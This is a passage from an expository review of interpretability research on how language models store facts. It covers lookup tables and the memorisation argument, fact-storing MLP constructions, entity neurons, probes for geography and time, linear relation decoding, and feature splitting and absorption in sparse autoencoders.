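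The team then distinguishes microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature picks out one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature covers many examples, such as "first name is George". In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input can help to find the answer. If one did, the network could use it to make good guesses about new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. ("Plays basketball" covers many athletes and would certainly help, but it is the answer the network has to produce.)

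The next step is about neurons. Over a finite set of inputs, we can write any neuron exactly as a weighted sum of microfeatures. A neuron with an activity of 3 for the basketball player LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is

3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge" + …

Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network's output is the sum of these tables, with the highest total for the right sport. The same is true of a network that classifies images, but there a neuron's table often has a much shorter summary, such as "vertical edge on the left", because edges help to tell objects apart. In pure memorisation no macrofeature is useful, so a neuron represents either an irrelevant one, such as the first name, or an arbitrary mixture of athletes.

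The team concludes that nobody can break such a lookup down into the meaningful intermediate steps that interpretability researchers usually look for, so the only complete explanation is the table itself.

The argument relies mostly on the definition, so how widely it applies depends on how many facts fit that definition. The team describes an intermediate case, memorisation with rules of thumb. In English plurals, for example, adding "s" is usually right, but "child" needs its own entry. A rule of thumb can also connect two facts about the same thing. If most blue points in a dataset are circles and most red ones are crosses, storing colour and shape together takes less room than storing each separately. In such cases we can expect meaningful intermediate steps for the part the rule covers and a list for the exceptions.

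The argument also allows for an answer that builds up gradually. If each neuron adds weak evidence for a sport, the partial sum is a meaningful intermediate state, such as "probably baseball", that a probe can read. The smooth rise in accuracy across Pythia's layers looks like this kind of buildup. The neurons would then form a heuristic ensemble, like the arithmetic neurons, but without a helix that gives them shared coordinates.

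### The size of the table

There are three possible sports, so storing each athlete's sport takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, or about 2,400 bits (300 bytes) for 1,500 athletes. This assumes that the reader already has the athletes in an agreed order. If the table also has to include the names, and each name is two tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, each name adds about 31 bits.

| What is written down | Approximate size in bits |
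|---|---|
| The sports, with the athletes in an agreed order | 2,400 |
| The names and the sports | 49,000 |
| The weights of the five MLP layers, at 16 bits each | 4,200,000,000 |

The table is far shorter than the network that implements it, but comparing their sizes is misleading because the same five layers also process every other word and name that Pythia reads. Even at one bit per weight, those layers would have room for about 110,000 tables of this size. The table also gives no output for names that aren't on it, while the network gives some output for any invented combination of names, such as Keith Jordan.

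If the answers are really arbitrary, a rule shorter than the table is very unlikely to exist. Descriptions that save 20 bits or more can cover less than one in a million of all possible tables, because there are so few of them. The athletes' sports may not be entirely arbitrary, however. The DeepMind team found that a probe reading only the vector for the last part of the name could beat a guess based on base rates, and they suspect that a name's cultural origin also carries some information. Suppose a rule based on names picked the right sport 60% of the time and its errors were spread evenly over the other two sports. It would save about 0.21 bits per athlete, or 320 bits in total, which is 13% of the table. To shorten the description overall, the rule itself would have to take fewer than 320 bits to write down, which leaves room for a few dozen informative surnames at most.

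Whether a fact is arbitrary also depends on what else the model stores. The three main North American leagues have 92 teams, and each team plays only one sport. A model that already stores each athlete's team needs to add only the sport of each team, which takes about 146 bits instead of 2,400. But an athlete's team is no more predictable than their sport, and storing it takes about 6.5 bits per athlete, so this reduces total storage only if the model would store the teams anyway. The Michael Jordan test gives no sign that Pythia uses such connections, since different facts about him relied on different neurons.

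Some facts are much less arbitrary. Cities have positions on a map and events have dates, so a model could use the distances between cities or the order of events. Canary strings, by contrast, are completely arbitrary. They are random sequences that benchmark makers insert into their files to detect leaks into training data. Some models can reproduce these strings, though no rule could help them do so.

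### A lookup with a short recipe

The memorisation argument rules out meaningful intermediate steps, but the lookup could still be organised in a simple way. The DeepMind team gave bagging as a possible example, in which every neuron is a weak, independent classifier and the network adds up their outputs. They saw no efficient way to search for such structure, because for each hypothesis they rejected there were many similar ones that were harder to test. They also doubted that finding it would be of much practical use. They suggested instead tracing a model's answer back to the training examples that influenced it, to explain why the model gives that answer rather than how it computes it.

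A Stanford group has since studied how lookups are organised by building them. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts with the minimum number of bits needed to store a table. With K keys (such as names) and V possible answers, there are V^K possible tables, so specifying one takes K × log₂ V bits. This gives the same 2,400 bits for the athletes, and about 15.6 million bits, or two megabytes, for a million people and 50,000 possible birthplaces. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to this minimum.

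To reach this rate, the construction starts with a gated MLP layer, the type Llama models use, and fixes one of its two input weight matrices at random values. The output is then linear in the remaining weights, so solving a system of linear equations can give every key any single number, using about two weights per key. Repeating this for each dimension of the output would take far too many weights. But the layer doesn't have to reproduce the answer's vector, as long as the right answer scores higher than all the others. A random projection down to roughly log V dimensions preserves this ranking, which brings the total to about K × log V weights.

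The constant in front depends on how well separated the answers' vectors are. Halving the separation, as the team measures it, means the layer needs about four times as many weights. For the evenly spread vectors that earlier constructions assumed, each weight must hold more bits as the number of facts grows, so the total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor.

This bound is for a layer that can store any table. A table that follows a rule could take far less space, so the bound doesn't show that real facts need this much. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the number of weights language models use to store F facts grows at close to the best possible rate, F log F. If so, a better description could compress the weights that hold facts only a little, though this compares growth rates and could hide a sizeable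 constant factor.

Garcia and colleagues also replaced the two-step construction with a single formula, which needs no training. For a query q, such as the vector for a name, the layer's output is

MLP(q) = (1/F) × [ v₁K(k₁, q) + v₂K(k₂, q) + … ]

where kᵢ is a stored key, vᵢ is its answer, and K measures how similar two vectors are after the layer's first half has processed them. That half consists of two random matrices whose outputs the layer multiplies together, entry by entry. The layer returns a blend of all the stored answers, weighted by how closely each key matches the query. Neuroscientists and computer scientists call a memory of this kind Hebbian.

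The multiplication makes the lookup work on names. With random matrices, K is on average proportional to the square of the ordinary dot product. Suppose that each name is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, all perpendicular and of equal length, and that the memory has stored Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players. With the ordinary dot product, the query "Michael Jordan" matches the first entry with strength 1 and the second with strength 0. The invented "Michael Duncan" matches each with strength 0.5, so both queries give basketball a total of 1. After squaring, Michael Jordan still scores 1, but Michael Duncan scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Squaring therefore separates the real name from the invented one in a single layer, which is the effect the DeepMind team hoped to find in the hashing layers.

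In tests with evenly spread vectors, the constructed layers needed 6–10 times as many weights as layers trained by gradient descent. A variant fitted to the specific facts came within a factor of three when the layer sat inside a transformer. The attention layers in a transformer pass on a slightly wrong key, and the lookup still works if the error is at most about √(d / (F log F)), where d is the number of dimensions and F is the number of facts, so attention has to identify the name more exactly as the layer holds more facts.

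The neurons in a constructed layer hold products of random projections, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would find nothing meaningful, as the memorisation argument predicts. But the argument doesn't exclude an exact description of the whole layer, and here that description takes one line. The line includes a sum over all F facts, which still have to be listed. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the Stanford group used this knowledge of how the layer works to change the facts stored in a one-layer transformer, by replacing its whole MLP with a newly built one.

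Whether trained models store facts in the same way remains open. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) offers its formula as a theoretical account of why language models store facts so efficiently. The account is plausible because a simple construction can reach the same rate. But other constructions also reach it, including an earlier one by the same team, so the rate alone can't show which of them a model like Pythia resembles.

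### One neuron for Barack Obama

A lookup table could also be readable one neuron at a time, with a neuron for each person or place. The DeepMind team had thought this too inefficient to be likely, but Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found something close to it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. They call these neurons entity cells, after the old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

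They took 200 well-known people, places and other entities from a question-answering dataset. For each one, they gave the model prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They ranked the neurons by the square of their average activity divided by its variation across prompts, which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. The top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

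To test whether the model depends on these neurons, the researchers reversed the sign of their activity. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activity by −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this check.

The researchers then tested whether one neuron could make the model recall a person without the name. They wrote questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. On the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron or none. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities tested, and using several raised this only to 42.

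Obama's neuron was also the top one for most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris was the same in several languages. This suggests that these neurons represent the entity and not a particular spelling. However, some different entities share a neuron, such as Troy and Helen of Troy, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activity at the end of the name, so some of these neurons may respond partly to the shared word.

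The researchers chose how strongly to activate each neuron separately for each entity, from values up to 200 times the normal shift, which makes the recall figures optimistic. They used only two prompts per entity and tested only popular entities. They also found candidate entity cells in the early layers of all six other models they examined, but the evidence that those models rely on them was weaker.

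The result contrasts with Fact Finding, where nine facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. The models and tests differ, and silencing one neuron in Pythia may have little effect if several neurons do the same job. Famous entities may also be a special case. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons, so the first six layers could give at most 114,000 entities a neuron each, and those neurons also serve other functions. Rarer names would have to share neurons, so a single neuron would no longer identify a single entity.

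Where entity cells exist, they shorten the part of the description that covers recognising entities, because the model has to recognise "Barack Obama" only once, however many facts it stores about him. For 200 entities with ten facts each, that means 200 recognitions instead of 2,000. The description still needs a line for each entity, and each neuron's output vector has to carry the information particular to that entity or point later layers to it. Knowing which neuron recognises Obama doesn't help us find the one for Paris or predict who Obama's wife is.

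### Many neurons, each related to the fact

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a different arrangement, in which facts are spread out but the pieces can still be interpreted. In this study, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

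Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the DeepMind team's finding that the lookup has no single location. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers don't need a new set of labels for each layer.

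One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John". The inputs that activate it look like an arbitrary mixture of topics, as the memorisation argument would lead us to expect, but its output can be described in one word.

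This conflicts less with the memorisation argument than it seems to. The argument concerns the step from the name to the answer, and the neuron that adds "John" acts near the end of a 32-layer model, when earlier layers may already have found the answer. "John" is also the kind of macrofeature the DeepMind team set aside, because it is all or part of the answer. Questions about a password cracker or a Gospel also supply concepts related to the answer, whereas an athlete's name alone supplies much less.

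Labelling a neuron doesn't shorten the list of facts. The label "adds John" covers many facts, but predicting when the neuron fires requires knowing which questions have John as their answer, and there is no rule for that. Describing every neuron can even make the account longer. If each of the 1,500 athletes' sports depended on 20 neurons, a full description would list 30,000 links between neurons and athletes, compared with 1,500 entries in the table. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for every neuron in a model, but these links would still have to be listed.

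Readable pieces can also help check whether a model still holds a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A researcher who had only a table of questions and the models' wrong answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

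## Cities, dates and relations: facts whose answers have a geometry

An athlete's sport is one of a few unordered labels, but a city's location is a point on a map, and the year someone died is a point on a line. If a model arranges cities as a map, two coordinates are enough to locate each one. The model still has to get from each name to its coordinates, and it's usually hard to tell where a place is from its name.

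### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. For each set, they trained a linear probe on some of the names to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, and tested it on the rest.

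| What the probe predicts | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Proximity error, 70B, with a whole region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
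| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The proximity error is the share of names whose predicted points lie closer to a given name's true location than that name's own predicted point does. Random guessing gives 0.5. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one, and accuracy rose with model size. Results were worst for New York, probably because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

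As with the athletes' sports, the probe's success on names it wasn't trained on shows that the model represents them all in the same coordinate system, but not that anyone could work out Lyon's location from its name.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a second worry, that the model might have no map, only a separate direction for each country. A probe for latitude could then add up 46 times the "in France" direction, 36 times the "in Japan" direction, and so on. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and the map would exist only in the probe. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The error for places in those countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

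Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis on the same places and historical figures and found that most of the accuracy comes from sorting by country. Guessing the average position of each place's true country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for the probe on Llama 2 7B. Within a country, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probe did worse than a constant guess. For historical figures, the median error in death year was 95 years, and within a century the probe put people in almost random order.

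The model's activations do contain some finer detail about where places lie within countries. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a list of countries could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. A single worldwide latitude direction therefore seems to miss part of what the model represents about position.

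Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a probe that searches for any smooth functions of position or time that a linear readout can recover from the activations, without assuming that the model uses latitude and longitude. Modell rotated the 32 best functions for places in the United States so that each was close to zero for most places, and many of them then picked out single states. The five best functions for release dates picked out decades. The map is still a two-dimensional sheet, but it bends through so many dimensions that a linear readout can isolate one state from its neighbours, and describing it begins to resemble listing the states.

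Modell also moved the model's activations along the time curve, and the model completed sentences about famous songs, films and books with the targeted year. The timeline therefore passes the intervention test, which Modell didn't run on the map.

### The cost of 10,000 cities

A model would need about 133,000 bits to locate 10,000 cities to within 1% of the map's height and width. Each axis has 100 possible values, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so each city takes about 13.3 bits. A grid cell measures about 200 kilometres from north to south and, at the equator, 400 kilometres from east to west. Leaving out the oceans, which cover about 70% of the planet, saves less than two bits per city.

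The map also has to be written down, but only once. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so two directions in it, at 16 bits per number, take about 131,000 bits, roughly as many as the list of 10,000 cities. With a million cities, the list would take 13.3 million bits, while the two directions would take the same number as before.

Someone who knows where 9,999 of the cities are can't work out where the last one is, beyond what hints such as a Spanish-sounding name suggest. The memorisation argument from the previous section therefore applies to the step from name to position, even though the positions aren't arbitrary. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks about 5,075 real cities, which were given random identification numbers so that there were no such hints. The coordinates form an ordinary map, but the model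 has to learn the location for each number separately.

A rule can help when the input is a position. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained language models to describe places in Los Angeles and London. The models could recover what they had seen in training from coordinates written as text, but they described unseen areas better when given a continuous encoding of location. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so a model can infer what an unseen location is like from the places around it, which it can't do from an unfamiliar name alone.

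The probe results suggest that Llama 2 7B stores much less than 13.3 bits per place, or at least that a linear probe recovers much less. If positions and errors are roughly bell-shaped, an R² of 0.88 corresponds to ½ log₂(1/0.12) ≈ 1.5 bits per axis, or about 3 bits per place. Newer models also know locations only coarsely. According to *GPSBench* (2026), models do well on country-level questions about coordinates, but all of them score below 25% on city-level ones. Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models got the other right to within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, did best with 12.4%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on general geographic knowledge rather than a memorised database of coordinates. That is plausible, but this knowledge still includes an entry for each city that links its name to a country or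 region.

### When the map saves space

A map shortens the description most for facts that follow from positions. Ten thousand cities form about 50 million pairs, and 20,000 coordinates are enough to work out how far apart any two cities are and which is further north. Listing each city's country separately takes log₂ 195 ≈ 7.6 bits a city, or 76,000 bits. With the coordinates already stored, a table that gives the country for each of the roughly 3,000 land cells takes about 23,000 bits, plus corrections for cells that contain a border. But a model that needed only the countries would use fewer bits by storing them directly, without the coordinates, so the map is worth storing only if the model uses it for many kinds of question. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that models use their maps and timelines for wider inference, but they didn't show it.

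Finding a map in a model's activations is also weak evidence that the model has saved space. Barenholtz recovered much of the geography from static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59, and vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached 0.79. Places in the same region share languages, institutions and weather, so their names appear near similar words and get similar vectors. This produces a rough map even though the embeddings are stored as a table with a separate row for each word.

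*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models develop geometric representations even when they memorise facts with no redundancy to exploit, and even when a plain table of associations would be just as short and easier to learn. The paper leaves the cause as an open question. If the finding holds, a neat shape doesn't show that the model found a shorter way to store the facts.

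### One map for a whole relation

Compression could also work across facts of the same kind. The model has to store that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, but it might use one operation to read the capital out of any country's representation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, from "plays the instrument" to the superlative forms of adjectives. For each relation they looked for a formula

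o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (such as France) in a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix W and the constant vector b are the same for every subject. The team calculated W by measuring how a small change in s changes o for eight examples and averaging the results. These measurements underestimate how strongly o responds to larger changes, so a single number β (2.25 for GPT-J) corrects for this.

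They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked how often it gave the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model on most subjects. It matched about 85% of the time for capital cities, 80% for athletes' sports and 93% for superlatives, but only 41–46% for people's occupations. No linear method got above 6% for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. The team also ran the formula backwards to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the formula gave "guitar" instead of "trumpet". When they made that change, the model answered "guitar".

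The formula reads facts out but doesn't store them. It worked much worse when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the name's vector before the early layers had processed it. Those layers first have to add what the model has learned about the subject, and the Google DeepMind team failed to break this lookup into steps.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) give a reason why the formula works for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, it matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a second readout from prompts that mention no relation, such as "France is known for". The higher this readout ranked the model's own answers, right or wrong, the better the formula tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. A fact seems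 easy to read out if it is among the things the model most readily associates with the subject.

The number of possible answers also affects the scores. Relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, are easy because the formula only has to choose among a handful. Relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer, such as a person's father or a company's chief executive, fail almost regardless of what the subject's vector contains. Scoring only the first token can also give credit for very little knowledge. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

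The team also tested what each part of the formula contributes. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and fitted one formula for capitals and one for largest cities. The capital formula gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. When they replaced its subject-dependent part, βWs, with the one from the largest-city formula, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With the constant part alone, it gave none. The subject-dependent part supplies what the model associates with the country, and the constant part selects the kind of answer.

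### Maps that share properties

A complete description may not need a full matrix for each relation if several relations can share a subject term. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, compressed the matrices for all 47 relations together by replacing them with a small network of shared components. In GPT-J each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 788 million in total. The network has fewer than a million parameters and matched the facts better than the original matrices did.

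They explain the saving by testing each relation's matrix on the subjects of every other relation. The matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were nearly interchangeable. Many of the matrices that output a country were too, whether the subject was a landmark or a language. The matrices seem to extract broad properties, such as gender or country, so relations that need the same property can use the same matrix.

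The compressed network did only moderately well, however, on facts it had not seen. In a larger set of 79 relations, it got 42% of these facts right, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. Outside arithmetic, it could produce a matrix for a relation missing from its training only if that relation was almost a duplicate of one it had seen. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", its matrices for new arithmetic relations gave the right answer 96% of the time. Addition has a rule that links one relation to the next, which relations such as capitals and currencies lack.

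Storing these matrices takes more bits than listing the facts. The 47 relations cover about 11,000 facts, and the first token of each answer takes about 15.6 bits to write down, for a total of about 170,000 bits. A million parameters at 16 bits each take 16 million bits. The comparison is a little unfair, because the matrices describe how the model reads out an answer for any subject, including thousands that aren't in the dataset. They replace a separate description of the readout for each fact, but the early layers still have to supply the facts.

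*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) makes the same division in a case simple enough for proofs. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random one-to-one facts, such as which of N subjects goes with which attribute, for R different relations. They proved that subject vectors with on the order of R log N dimensions are enough. Each subject's vector is a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP layer selects the attribute for the relation in the question. The N subject vectors together contain on the order of N × R × log N numbers, and a plain list of random facts takes about N × R × log₂ N bits. In this construction, the list takes up almost all of the storage, and the rule for reading it takes little. Real facts are correlated, so they might take less space.

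### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied which parts of a model read out facts, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete experiments. On prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they measured how much each attention head raised the score of each possible answer, and how much of that increase came from the words of the subject and how much from those of the relation.

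Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome, regardless of the question. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of the whole class of possible answers. These contributions add up, so the correct answer can score highest even if no single part identifies it. For example, if the subject heads add 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 points to Italy, Spain and every other country, Italy gets 4 points and the others get 2.

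This mechanism makes the computation much shorter to describe. Suppose a model stores ten facts about each of 1,000 subjects. Instead of describing 10,000 separate paths from question to answer, a researcher could describe ten lists of plausible answers and a few heads that read out whatever the subject's vector contains. One subject head in Pythia extracts many related facts about countries, including currencies and cities, which fits the shared properties that Christ and colleagues found. The subjects' vectors still hold all 10,000 facts. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts and mostly covers the heads' direct effect on the output, so it may miss other steps.

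### Facts that follow from other facts

A list of facts takes fewer bits to store if some can be inferred from others. Hernandez and colleagues' dataset has 947 landmarks with their continents. Recording which of five continents each landmark is in takes 2.3 bits per landmark, or about 2,200 bits in total. If the model already stores each landmark's country, it only needs to store the continent of each of the 195 countries, which takes about 450 bits, 80% less than before. But storing the countries takes 7,200 bits, so the total for both facts falls by only about a fifth.

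A model can partly guess dates in a similar way. A death year in Gurnee and Tegmark's data could be any of 3,000 years, so specifying it takes 11.6 bits. Given the birth year, about 100 possibilities remain, and specifying one takes 6.6 bits. This saves about 5 bits per person, or 184,000 bits for all 37,539 historical figures. But the model still has to store or derive the birth year, and it has to store the remaining 6.6 bits separately for each person.

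Rules of thumb, in the sense of the previous section, also partly predict a city's currency and language (from its country), a person's native language (from their birthplace) and most superlatives (add "-est", with exceptions such as "best"). A father's surname can often be guessed from his child's, but the tests above wouldn't detect this because they score the first token of the answer, which is usually part of the first name. By contrast, knowing who runs one company reveals almost nothing about who runs another.

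Models don't necessarily use these connections. A person who has learned that Paris is the capital of France can also say which country has Paris as its capital, but language models trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer it in the other. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest it happens because the circuit they found reads "Paris" from the vector for "France", and training that circuit doesn't train one that would read "France" from the vector for "Paris". Their evidence is indirect, but if they are right, a model can store two entries for a pair of facts that a shorter description would combine into one.

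## Context-dependent features: finer pieces of one thing or separate things

A list of facts has to be long because one fact seldom predicts another. Feature dictionaries are also long because they often contain many features for the same word or topic, each active in its own kind of text, and larger dictionaries contain more of these features. The list can shrink a great deal if they are pieces of something simpler, but not if each has a separate function.

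In 2023, an Anthropic team trained dictionaries of several sizes on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A dictionary of 16,384 features had one for "the" in machine learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, another for abstract algebra ("quotient" and "subgroup"), and another for writing about gravitation ("spacetime"). A larger dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". It also had a chain of features that together predicted a legal phrase from software licences about "fitness for a particular purpose", each predicting the next piece.

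Some features depend on context in a more systematic way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. It was also active on division by zero and other programming errors. Another feature was active on the name of a function, such as "bar", only if the code defined that function to add numbers, either directly or by calling another function that did. A list of names could not replace this feature, because programmers can give a function any name.

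### Splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the ideal case as a set of narrow features that together cover the broad one and hardly overlap.

The larger 2023 dictionaries split a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 512 features, there was one for all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decoded to ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. The tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so the token after a digit token won't start with a digit. The digit feature therefore supports its own prediction, in addition to labeling the text more finely.

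The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with 1 million features, had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. Larger dictionaries also had features with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. The chance of having one passed 50% when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably need a dictionary almost a hundred times larger. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

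A dictionary can still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. The Anthropic team pointed out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated new features from finer versions of old ones by moving features between dictionaries. If adding a feature from a large dictionary to a small one lowers the small one's error, the feature carries new information. If the error rises, the small dictionary already represented that information, which is now included twice. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Where one of these, a feature for the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere,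 compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So at least at these small sizes, much of what a larger dictionary adds is new information.

### Absorption

Splitting can also make the broad feature fail to activate on some words it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, which made up the difference. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter, but it had little effect if the "starts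 with S" component was removed from the feature first.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", each of length one and at right angles. The word "short" always activates both, so its vector is s + h. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features, with strengths that add up to 2. A dictionary with a feature pointing along s + h needs only that feature, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the dictionary recovered each one. When one occurred only alongside another, the dictionary merged their two directions, and the broader feature stopped activating when the narrower one was present.

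Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average rates of up to about 0.35. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category. The broad feature comes to mean "starts with S, but isn't one of the words with its own feature", so a researcher has to list the exceptions to describe it. The model's rule is much simpler, because a linear probe reads the first letter of "short" along the same direction as for other words. The extra length of the description therefore comes from the dictionary in this case.

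A different trade-off appears when several narrow concepts are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a dictionary does better to keep a single feature for the whole family. If k members are active and each costs a penalty λ, separate features cost kλ. One shared fruit feature costs λ but loses each member's own detail, an error of r² each, where r is how far a member departs from the shared direction. The two costs are equal when

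λ = r²k / (k − 1)

With three active members and r = 0.5, the dictionary should switch to the shared feature once the penalty exceeds 0.375. The same model can therefore appear to have one fruit feature or three, depending on the penalty the researcher chose.

A dictionary can reconstruct its data accurately and still make these errors. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on synthetic data with known nested features. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. Changing the training may help. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual practice of scoring sparsity one input at a time, and reports less of both after adding a training term that rewards choosing features consistently across inputs.

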